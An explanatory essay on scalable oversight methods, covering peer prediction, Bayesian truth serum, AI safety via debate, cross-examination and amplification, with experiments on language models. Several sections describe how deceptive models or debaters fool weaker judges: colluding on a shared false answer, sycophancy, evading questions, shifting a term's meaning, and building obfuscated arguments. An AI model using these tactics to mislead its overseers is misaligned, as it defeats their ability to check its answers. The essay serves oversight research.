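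Under peer prediction, the judge turns the report "faulty" into a forecast that the other roofer will say "faulty" with probability 10/26, or 38%, and "sound" into a forecast of 16/74, or 22%. She then pays by the quadratic rule, using the other roofer's report as the outcome. A roofer who has seen a fault believes the probability is 38%, so he expects a payment of 0.763 if he says "faulty" and 0.735 if he says "sound". One who has seen no fault expects 0.831 if he says "sound" and 0.802 if he says "faulty". Each roofer therefore does best by being honest as long as the other is honest, and the judge never has to learn the state of any roof.

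She does need to know the 38% and the 22%. Honesty is also only one of the stable arrangements. If both roofers say "sound" every time, each earns 0.953, and either would earn less by answering differently. Honest inspection earns each of them 0.813 on average, so they can earn more by skipping the inspection and giving her no information.

Shared error does harm even if nobody colludes. Suppose the same person taught both roofers to read condensation stains as leaks. They will agree with each other and collect their payments. If one of them realizes that the stain is only condensation, he should still expect the other to report a leak, so he may lose money by telling the judge the truth.

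Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, removes the need to know the probabilities in advance. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Mytsyk and colleagues write the score of a respondent who gives answer k as

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_{j}\bar{x}_j\log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

where x̄ⱼ is the share of respondents who actually gave answer j, ȳⱼ is the (geometric) average of the shares they predicted, yⱼ is this respondent's own prediction, and α sets the weight of the second part. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions.

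If 40% of roofers say "faulty" after all of them predicted 25%, those who said "faulty" earn log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, for their answer. Those who said "sound" earn log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Roofers expect to earn more by answering honestly because people take their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A roofer who sees a fault therefore expects "faulty" to be a more common answer than his colleagues predict.

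In a large group of respondents who share the same background beliefs, no one expects to gain by lying under this rule if everyone else is honest. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the score is zero, so the roofers can no longer profit by always saying "sound". They can still all report the opposite of what they believe, which earns the same as telling the truth.

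### Peer prediction with language models

Language models suit these rules in some ways, since a developer can ask them thousands of questions and use the payment directly as a training reward. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* that paying models simply for agreeing invites them to settle on the same false answer. In their method, several models judge whether another model's answers are correct. For each pair of judging models, the researchers split the questions into two batches and count how often each combination of verdicts occurs, which gives a two-by-two table for each batch. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants, where a determinant is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other.

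The roofer example shows why this discourages empty agreement. Over 100 roofs, honest reports give a determinant of 10 × 58 − 16 × 16 = 324. If one roofer always says "sound", a whole row of the table is zero, which makes the determinant zero. But a roofer who always reports the opposite of what he sees gets the same payment as an honest one, because his determinant is −324 in both batches and the two are multiplied. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over earlier methods on benchmarks including GPQA, without retraining any model.

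*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) is the most relevant work for an overseer who is weaker than the models she oversees. It uses a small model, called the expert, to measure how much one strong model's answer helps to predict another's, so the small model never has to judge which answer is right. The small model estimates the probability of the second answer before and after reading the first. The first answer's score is the logarithm of the later estimate minus the logarithm of the earlier one. For example, an answer that raises the estimate from 1% to 4% scores log 4, or about 1.4.

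Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 fields, and they used the answer key only to measure the result. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that produced the scores had just 135 million parameters. It worked better than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's direct verdicts. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size ratio was more than 100.

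Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the small model to a juror. A juror who could solve the case alone barely needs the witness, but a weaker one relies on the testimony, so good and bad testimony affect her predictions more. But the method got worse with larger scoring models. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a scoring model of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The larger model did better (0.24) when it simply graded the answers. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend to be low because an answer is either correct or not. They suggest testing several scoring models on tasks with known answers, but an overseer then has to trust that the best model on those tasks is still the best on questions nobody can check.

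The correlation between score and accuracy also varied widely by subject, averaging 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The guarantee covers only the case where a single model lies and the others are honest. When at least two of four models were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter scoring model gave the deceptive models higher scores. A much smaller scoring model still favoured honesty when two models were deceptive and gave mixed results when three were. If a developer's models all have the same reason to deceive, honest ones may well be in the minority.

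Mytsyk and colleagues need only one model, which they ask the same true-or-false question 64 times. They treat the responses as a crowd and use Prelec's score as the training reward. They aim to reduce sycophancy, the habit of changing an answer to suit the user's stated opinion. When the user voiced an opinion on 100 test questions, training cut the share of answers that changed from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy from 80% to 93%. Accuracy fell by two percentage points when the user voiced no opinion, so training seems to have made the model more likely to stick to the answer it would give anyway, without adding to its knowledge.

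The method did about as well as training on the correct answers with the same algorithm, which is encouraging because it never sees those answers. But the results are fragile. Four other models of similar size showed no statistically significant drop in sycophancy under the ordinary prompt. When the researchers rewarded only surprisingly common answers and dropped the reward for accurate predictions, the model came to give the same answer to every question. One of the other four models collapsed in the same way, so they had to use an earlier version of it, chosen with the help of the answer key. It is also unclear whether Prelec's theory explains the success. A variant with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups failed to reduce sycophancy, while rewarding only accurate predictions worked nearly as well as the full score.

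Models also share errors, as the roofers with the same teacher did. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared wrong answers with three further responses from the same model. All three repeated the mistake for four of nine errors by DeepSeek and two of eight by Sonnet. Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a whole panel gave the same wrong answer to 4 of 198 science problems, each time because the models shared a convention or a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues treat the majority verdict of their judging models as correct, so their method would reward such an answer. Prelec's score gives no reward for a mistake that everyone makes and predicts, but it doesn't encourage the right answer either.

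## Adding an informed opponent

Peer prediction pays roofers for reports that fit together, so neither has a reason to tell the homeowner that the other is wrong. She could instead pay for criticism by having two roofers inspect the roof and giving the job to whichever makes the better case. If one invents a fault, the other knows where the story is weak and wins the job by showing her.

### The debate game

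Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems in this way. Their game runs as follows:

1. Two debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

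Developers would train both debaters to win. After training, they could ask the model for an answer and skip the debate, because it should have learned to give answers it could defend.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change her mind after every statement, so she shouldn't stop as soon as she feels sure. The debate ends when one debater has no reply that would change her mind.

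If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can assess, instead of listing everything that matters about beaches, prices and weather. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't tell whether a move is good but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game. In an idealised version of debate, a judge with little computing time could settle a very large class of problems, known as PSPACE.

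Under a rule meant to keep debates short, a debater loses if his opponent shows that even one of his points is wrong. This rule suits a chain of reasoning better than a case that rests on many weak clues. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each clue, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater has overstated his confidence in it. A debater may also claim that nobody could settle the question in the space allowed, but he has to defend that claim like any other.

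### When honesty wins

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To see what this requires of the judge, suppose a question has two possible answers, and the winning debater scores 1 and the loser 0. If both debaters give the same answer, each wins half the time. If only one is honest, the judge sides with that debater with probability p.

| Average payoff to a debater | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
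|---|---|---|
| Being honest | 0.5 | p |
| Lying | 1 − p | 0.5 |

If p is 0.7, a debater facing an honest opponent scores 0.5 by being honest and 0.3 by lying. Against a liar, the scores are 0.7 and 0.5. Both debaters therefore do best by being honest, and the judge hears the right answer twice. If p is 0.4, both do best by lying, so the judge hears the same wrong answer twice and neither debater disputes it.

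The value of p depends on how the judge handles objections. Suppose each debater raises one objection to the other's answer. She accepts a sound objection with probability r and an unsound one with probability e, judging each separately. If she accepts exactly one, its author wins, and otherwise she tosses a coin. The honest debater's chance of winning is then

$$p = \frac{1 + r - e}{2}$$

The honest debater wins more than half the time if r is larger than e, meaning the judge accepts sound objections more often than unsound ones. She doesn't need to know the answer herself. With r at 0.7 and e at 0.3, his chance of winning, p, is 0.7. But he also has to find the sound objection. If he finds it only half the time and otherwise has nothing to say, r drops to 0.35 and p to 0.525, which leaves him almost no advantage.

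Debate can also fail when the judge favors the honest debater on average. Suppose she sides with the honest debater 90% of the time on three-quarters of all questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Her average is 70%, but debaters who can tell the two kinds of question apart will both lie on the second kind, and she will get all of those wrong. Irving and colleagues worry about this where people hold strong prior beliefs, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion.

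In the game, neither debater has to lie, but in most experiments researchers assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. These experiments measure p, so the accuracy they report isn't the accuracy that fully trained debaters would produce. Such debaters would give only right answers to a judge with a p of 0.7 on every question. If a judge had a higher average p but was reliably wrong on a few topics, they would give wrong answers on those topics.

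### The pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network they had trained to recognise a digit from a few of its inked pixels, chosen at random. It classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

Two programs that saw the whole image debated which digit it showed. Each named a digit, and then they took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time to the judge. They couldn't misreport a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones, and they picked each by simulating thousands of ways the game might continue. One program always defended the right digit. The researchers counted it as the winner only if it could beat all nine wrong digits. It won on 88.9% of images when the judge saw six pixels and on 85.2% when the judge saw four.

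Part of that improvement arose because the judge chose between only two digits in the debates, but among ten when it worked alone. In a second version, the judge again chose among all ten, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. Accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still 15 and 11.5 points better than with random pixels. The gap between the two versions also shows why debaters should state their answers first, since a liar who hasn't committed to a digit can switch to another wrong digit that fits the pixels already revealed.

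Most of the successful lies involved a few pairs of digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Both debaters knew the true digit, but they could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one couldn't show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Suppose the honest debater marks a thin rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar replies that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar has to invent something else. A claim about a pixel can count as evidence even if nobody reveals the pixel, because an opponent who knew the claim was false would use his one reveal to disprove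 it. In informal play, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but they left formal trials for later.

### Opposed interests

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, had already studied whether competition brings out the truth when parties can withhold evidence but the judge can verify whatever they show her. They found that she may not need competing parties if she is sophisticated and knows enough about the issue and about what each party wants. She can then take a party's silence as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable to it, as the buyers do in the unravelling argument. If she lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough to bring out all the evidence, but it can make up for what she lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

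Suppose a naive buyer assumes that any roof without a survey has the average grade of 5.5 on the surveyor's scale of 1 to 10. If two estate agents both earn more when the price is high, neither will show her a survey with a grade of 3. If one of them instead earns more when the price is low, he will show her every grade below 5.5, and the other will show her every grade above it. She then learns the grade every time, without having to work out what it means when an agent doesn't show her a survey.

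The homeowner's two roofers compete for the job, but both want there to be a job. Their rivalry may therefore help the homeowner learn which repair a damaged roof needs, but not that a sound roof needs none. The debate game avoids this problem by making one debater's gain the other's loss, although their interests are opposed only if winning is all they care about.

### An expert and a quack

Two parties may also compete using only claims they can't back up with evidence. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model a judge who must choose between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. Both want to be chosen, and they speak at the same time. They know which of them is the expert. The judge doesn't at first, but she has her own rough estimate of the truth.

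Suppose the question is how many more years the homeowner's roof will last, and any figure from 0 to 20 is equally likely. Her estimate is always within five years of the correct figure. If one roofer says 4 years, the other says 13, and she thinks 11, she can rule out the first figure and hire the second roofer. If both figures are within five years of hers, she can't tell which roofer to hire.

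In the equilibrium that is best for her, the expert tells the truth and the quack names a figure at random. Hörner and Onuchic derive the chance that she is left unable to tell them apart. If her estimate can be wrong by a fraction ε of half the scale, so that five years means ε = 0.5, she picks the expert with probability

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\varepsilon - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

| Largest error in her own estimate | She picks the expert | She learns the exact figure for certain |
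|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 90% |
| 5 years | 79% | 58% |
| 10 years | 67% | 33% |

The more a judge already knows, the more often she learns the exact answer. But the least informed judges reduce their uncertainty the most by listening, because even two conflicting figures narrow the range of possible answers a lot for someone who started with almost no idea.

The judge's way of breaking ties keeps the expert honest. A figure near the middle of the scale is the most likely to be close to the judge's own estimate. If she tossed a coin whenever both figures were plausible, a quack facing a judge with a five-year error would always want to say ten years. So she favours the more extreme of two plausible figures. In one version of the rule, she picks a figure at the very end of the scale 83% of the time. This doesn't make her less accurate, because the two figures are equally likely to be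 right, and it leaves the quack no better off saying ten than anything else. It also removes the expert's temptation to give an answer closer to the middle when the truth is alarming.

Irving and colleagues expect a longer exchange to help the judge, but Hörner and Onuchic prove that in their setting no form of debate would raise her chance of finding the expert. The two results are compatible because the roofers in Hörner and Onuchic's model can only make claims, which she can test only against the estimate she already had. The opponent in the debate game is useful because he can direct her to something she can check.

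The result also depends on her following the tie-breaking rule, and on the parties settling on this equilibrium rather than a worse one. In one worse equilibrium, both roofers say things unrelated to the roof and she picks at random. Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to people who compare the answers of two chatbots, only one of which has access to the facts. The uninformed chatbot's errors depend on the judge. If she trusts one chatbot more from the start, for example, the uninformed one gives safer, less extreme answers that she is more likely to find plausible.

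### Debates about a hidden text

Several experiments tested debate by letting the debaters read a story that the judge had little or no chance to read. These experiments are now dated because the models they used were much weaker than current ones, but they established most of what later work builds on.

The earliest study found no benefit from showing judges arguments for opposing answers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument came with one to three short excerpts. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question to look through the story and answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' excerpts, and some saw the arguments as well. Half of the questions had wrong answers that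 had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with the arguments added. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The writers had worked independently, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also kept only the 16 best of 32 judges and allowed them five minutes per judgment. Accuracy was again slightly lower with the arguments than without them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Giving judges a stronger reason to abstain when unsure removed the small gap in errors, but the arguments still didn't help.

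These results are weaker evidence about competition than they seem. The judges in the comparison group already had some of its benefits, because they saw excerpts that rival writers had picked. They could also search the story themselves. The experiments show only that a few hundred characters of argument added nothing to that evidence.

Michael and colleagues ran debates alongside their consultancies, with judges who never saw the full story. Their 19 participants included 12 students from a university debating team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. Consultants had twice that space. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter and revealed less of the story, on average 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges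 could rely on a claim without seeing a quotation for it if the opponent had failed to refute it.

When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate had no detectable advantage. GPT-4 repeated quotations and answered its opponent's points poorly. Human debates were the only setting in which the average judge scored better than they would have by stating even odds at the start.

The mistakes in human debates suggest that both sides could have done better. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. The holiday example shows the danger of this. But the dishonest debaters may have missed good strategies too, and those are harder to spot in a transcript. The experiment also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through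 and some of them took part themselves.

Khan and colleagues found an advantage for debate when the debaters were language models. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, in a transcript limited to 900 words. The researchers selected each argument from 16 drafts for its persuasiveness, as they had in consultancy. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge with no help and one that had read the story.

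| Experiment | What the judge had without debate | Accuracy without debate (%) | Accuracy with debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Story and excerpts | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Story and excerpts | 74.8 | 72.2 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Consultant | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Consultant | 80 | 78 |
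| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Consultant | 54 | 76 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Consultant | 78 | 88 |

Human judges in these debates could also tell fairly well when they were right. Khan and colleagues looked at judges who read a fixed transcript and kept only the answers given with at least 75% confidence. Accuracy rose to 94%, with 65% of the questions remaining.

Their most important finding was that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants had made them less accurate. The researchers used a tournament to give 20 versions of their debaters chess-style ratings, then had each version debate a copy of itself. Judges picked the right answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. Both sides of a debate became more convincing, but the side with the right answer improved more, the reverse of what had happened in consultancy.

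If this pattern holds generally, developers could make debates more truthful just by training models to win, without an answer key. The human experiments are consistent with it. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, although differences of this size could partly be chance.

The pattern may depend on the quotation checker. When Khan and colleagues removed verified quotations, judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Parrish and colleagues had likewise found that excerpts helped and arguments didn't. In both studies, the opponent seems to help mainly by supplying evidence the other side would have left out, while the surrounding argument gives a liar more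 ways to mislead the judge. Khan and colleagues also note that their models had already been trained in ways that favour honesty, so a deceptive model might not show the same pattern.

Later work trained debaters against copies of themselves and compared debate with stronger baselines. Results were mixed when nothing was hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges answered hard questions correctly 65.7% of the time with debate and 56.7% with a single consultant. Judges who read two separate consultants, one for each answer, were right 62.0% of the time, so most of the improvement came from reading both sides and less than 4 points came from having them respond to each other. Judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) turned to judges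 who reward the models.

### Holding a debater to one meaning

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), describe debates about physics, where a debater can't settle a dispute by quoting a passage. People at OpenAI debated questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one question, the judge has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

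Free-form debates didn't reliably work, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. Sometimes the dishonest debater framed the whole problem misleadingly, so that every later claim was true but the conclusion was wrong.

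The team then made the debaters narrow each dispute to one specific claim. This exposed a subtler trick, in which a dishonest debater uses an ambiguous term and changes its meaning when challenged. Suppose the debater argues that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" may mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the total displacement of ice and air would make it spill, but that total doesn't increase. The debater can therefore claim to have meant the ice alone if the opponent says the displacement hasn't increased, or both ice and air if the opponent says the water won't spill.

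Asking the dishonest debater what he means doesn't solve the problem, because by then he knows which part of the argument is under attack. The judge can't simply punish vagueness either, because each argument has to fit into 250 characters and honest debaters are also vague at that length. An honest debater could explain the trick, but the judge often found such explanations hard to follow.

Barnes and colleagues' answer is to question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has just made the claim about the iceberg and has seen nothing after that. The honest debater asks it whether "displacement" covers the air, and decides what to attack once he has the answer:

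- If the copy says "ice alone", he accepts that the displacement increases and disputes that the water spills.
- If it says "ice and air", he disputes that the displacement increases.
- If it gives different answers on different occasions, he shows the judge the contradiction.
- If it refuses to answer, he can quote the refusal when the debater later relies on the claim.

The questioning takes place away from the judge, so she reads only the answer that matters. The rules allow a debater to ask the same question several times. If the copy picks between two meanings at random each time, asking ten times will produce a contradiction 99.8% of the time. A copy that says "ice alone" nine times out of ten will contradict itself in about 65% of such sets. In the rest, it gives the same answer all ten times, which in effect commits it to that meaning. A liar therefore has to settle every detail of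 his argument at the start, before he knows which part his opponent will attack.

Restoring an earlier copy is simple with an AI system but impossible with a person, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the round in question. The opponent confirms what they meant, and the debate continues from there. This works only if both debaters act in good faith, since a losing debater could otherwise keep restarting.

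The other substitute, which they hadn't tested, uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate starts. If a debater suspects that his opponent has adjusted an answer to suit the later argument, the opponent's partner returns, reads only the early part of the debate and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the person who had seen less. A correct guess wins the debate for the challenger, because it suggests that the opponent did adjust his answer.

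The judge has a simpler task under these rules than in an ordinary debate. Barnes and colleagues tell her to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. She can then accept whatever both sides agree on, and she should rule against anyone she catches in a lie. The assumption can be false without doing harm, as long as it makes honesty the better strategy. Michael and colleagues gave their judges less strict instructions because real debaters make honest mistakes. In at least one of their debates, the debater arguing for the right answer lied because he believed it would help him win.

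Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several of their physics examples, though they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. Cross-examination also requires the honest debater to know where the flaw is, so it does not protect against an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can find the error with reasonable effort.

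## Breaking a long argument into steps the judge can check

Some arguments are too long for a judge to read, even though each step is simple. She may still be able to settle a dispute over such an argument if two debaters lead her to a single step they disagree on.

Suppose a company's ledger has 1,024 entries. Alice says they add up to £51,300, and Bob says £51,200. The judge has no time to add them up, so she asks Alice for the total of each half. Alice gives £25,600 for the first 512 entries and £25,700 for the last 512, and the judge checks that these add up to £51,300. If Alice's overall total is wrong, at least one of her half totals is wrong too. Bob says the second is wrong, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

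After ten halvings, only one entry is left, which Alice says is £150 and Bob says is £50. The judge looks it up. She has done ten small additions and read one entry. If Alice's total had been right, Alice could have given the true total of every half, and whichever halves Bob chose, the last entry would have matched her figure.

### What a debate can settle in principle

Each doubling of the ledger adds one round, so 100 halvings would settle a dispute over more than 10³⁰ entries. Nobody could write down a ledger that long, but the judge only needs a way to check any single entry. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a huge range. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but it can't test 10³⁰ of them. Alice states how many primes there are in the range and in each half of it, and Bob names a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this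 on the half Bob names until one number is left, and the judge tests it.

Halving also works for a long computation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. After enough rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The number of steps can be astronomical, but the contents of the memory must be short enough for the judge to read.

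This limit on memory defines the class of problems that a debate can settle. A procedure is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which computer scientists treat as a rough test of whether it is practical. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it runs. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who would get the right answer from a debate with polynomially many statements, if both debaters played perfectly. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only the questions in a class called P. If one party can show her a solution to check, she can also confirm a "yes" to the questions in NP, such as whether a conference schedule without conflicts exists.

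Debate also avoids a weakness of the payment rule that Azar and Micali proposed for counting problems. Under their rule, a prover whose count is off by one loses almost none of his payment. In a debate, the opponent can trace the error step by step to the one miscounted case, and the prover then loses the whole debate.

But the opponent has to know which half contains the miscount. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, not as a prediction about trained models. Their halving method for computations also fails if the steps involve chance, because a step then has no single correct result.

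### Handing out the sub-questions

A debate follows one path through an argument and ignores the rest. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, and an AI model answers all of them. Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) how the model learns to do this:

1. Developers train a first model to imitate a person doing small tasks.
2. The person takes on a larger task, hands parts of it to the model and combines the answers.
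3. Developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working as a team.
4. The second model takes the first one's place, and the cycle starts again.

In the ledger example, the first model would learn to add two entries, the second four, and the tenth all 1,024, though the person never adds more than two numbers at a time. At each step, the next model learns to give the person's combined answer, without anyone picking a winner.

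In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person judges work with the help of AI assistants. To rate a long financial report, she might ask one assistant to check the sums and another to compare the claims with their sources. Each assistant learned its job from her ratings of simpler work. Her ratings of the reports then train a model to write them, and that model may later help her judge something harder.

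Errors can build up in both methods. Adding up the ledger takes 1,024 look-ups and 1,023 additions. If each is right 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent and don't cancel out, the total is right only 13% of the time. In a debate between two reliable debaters, the verdict depends on the judge's ten additions and one look-up, and she gets all of them right 98.9% of the time. In recursive reward modelling, if an assistant always misses one kind of error, that error will affect the person's ratings, and the next model will learn from them.

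### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect, a number they call debate query complexity. They treat a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts them all or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, then looks at its two inputs and its output. For a circuit of s gates, she therefore reads at most

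$$\log_2(s) + 3$$

bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits, and 20 of them only tell her where to look.

The judge can also hand over most of her own reasoning to the debaters. Alice could write out any polynomial-time judge's procedure as a circuit, and Bob could point to a wrong gate if there is one. So if a debate can settle a question of n bits, the judge needs to inspect only O(log n) bits, a number that grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. The problems a debate can settle with the judge inspecting O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the addition of a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the question.

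If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question, because each bit she reads can at most double the number of places she might look next. Letting her make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time would lower this minimum by at most about three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 bits are enough for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. But if the judge's procedure takes n³ gates, their formula gives 63 bits, which is still very few.

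The count leaves out most of the work, which is Alice writing down a million gate values and Bob finding the wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both have unlimited computing power and leave open whether the result holds without that assumption.

A bit also doesn't measure human effort. A judge can read a gate's output at a glance, but if the bit stands for "this clause is fair to the tenant", a lawyer could need all afternoon to work out whether it is right. How such questions of human judgment would change the count is another open problem.

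### When neither side can find the error

Bob could find the wrong half of the ledger by adding it up. Now suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right, and one is wrong. Bob knows for other reasons that her conclusion is false, but neither of them knows which step is wrong. He can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. If the judge checks steps at random, she has to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

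This is an obfuscated argument, and to the judge it looks much like an honest one. If all 1,000 steps were sound, a dishonest Bob could still insist that there was a mistake he couldn't find. In either case, almost any step the judge checks will be right.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described the problem after further debates on physics questions. Its simplest example is RSA-2048, an enormous number known not to be prime although its factors are unknown. A liar who claims that it is prime picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger than X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But if he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. He can offer a proof that the test for primes is reliable, but the liar can reply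 that the proof must contain an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat a debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that the proof is much simpler than a search for factors, so an error in it would have been found. Their physics arguments lacked this weakness. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

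They give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, since F is false. So exactly one of them is wrong, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. Alice can then split each claim in the same way. Ten rounds of halving were enough to find the error in the ledger, but here ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, only one of which is false, so the error is harder to find.

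Honest arguments can also grow very long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. The two debaters' probabilities for any single step differed by at most about four percentage points. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

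The problem arises partly because experts can be justifiably sure of an answer without being able to prove it in steps a layperson could check. A physicist, for example, may be sure because she has solved hundreds of similar problems. One commenter suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but feared that an expert's sense that an approach will get messy would be just as hard to justify to the judge.

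Amplification has the same weakness. The person, or a model imitating her, may split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, and sometimes the only way to tell a bad split from a good one is to go through the whole tree.

The evidence for the problem is limited. Barnes and Christiano's team built the physics examples themselves, and when a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes said the team hadn't tested this systematically. It is also unclear how often models would discover such arguments in training, though Barnes suspected models might be better at finding them than people are.

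### Writing the argument out in full

Another commenter proposed that each debater write down a complete argument, in terms the judge can understand, for the other to search for mistakes. Barnes replied that this works only if the argument is short enough to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves what this kind of debate can achieve. One debater, Alice, writes out every step, the other, Bob, names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

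An honest Bob can always find the error because he can check each step himself. Checking them takes him little more time than working through the argument once, even if a dishonest Alice has unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much time.

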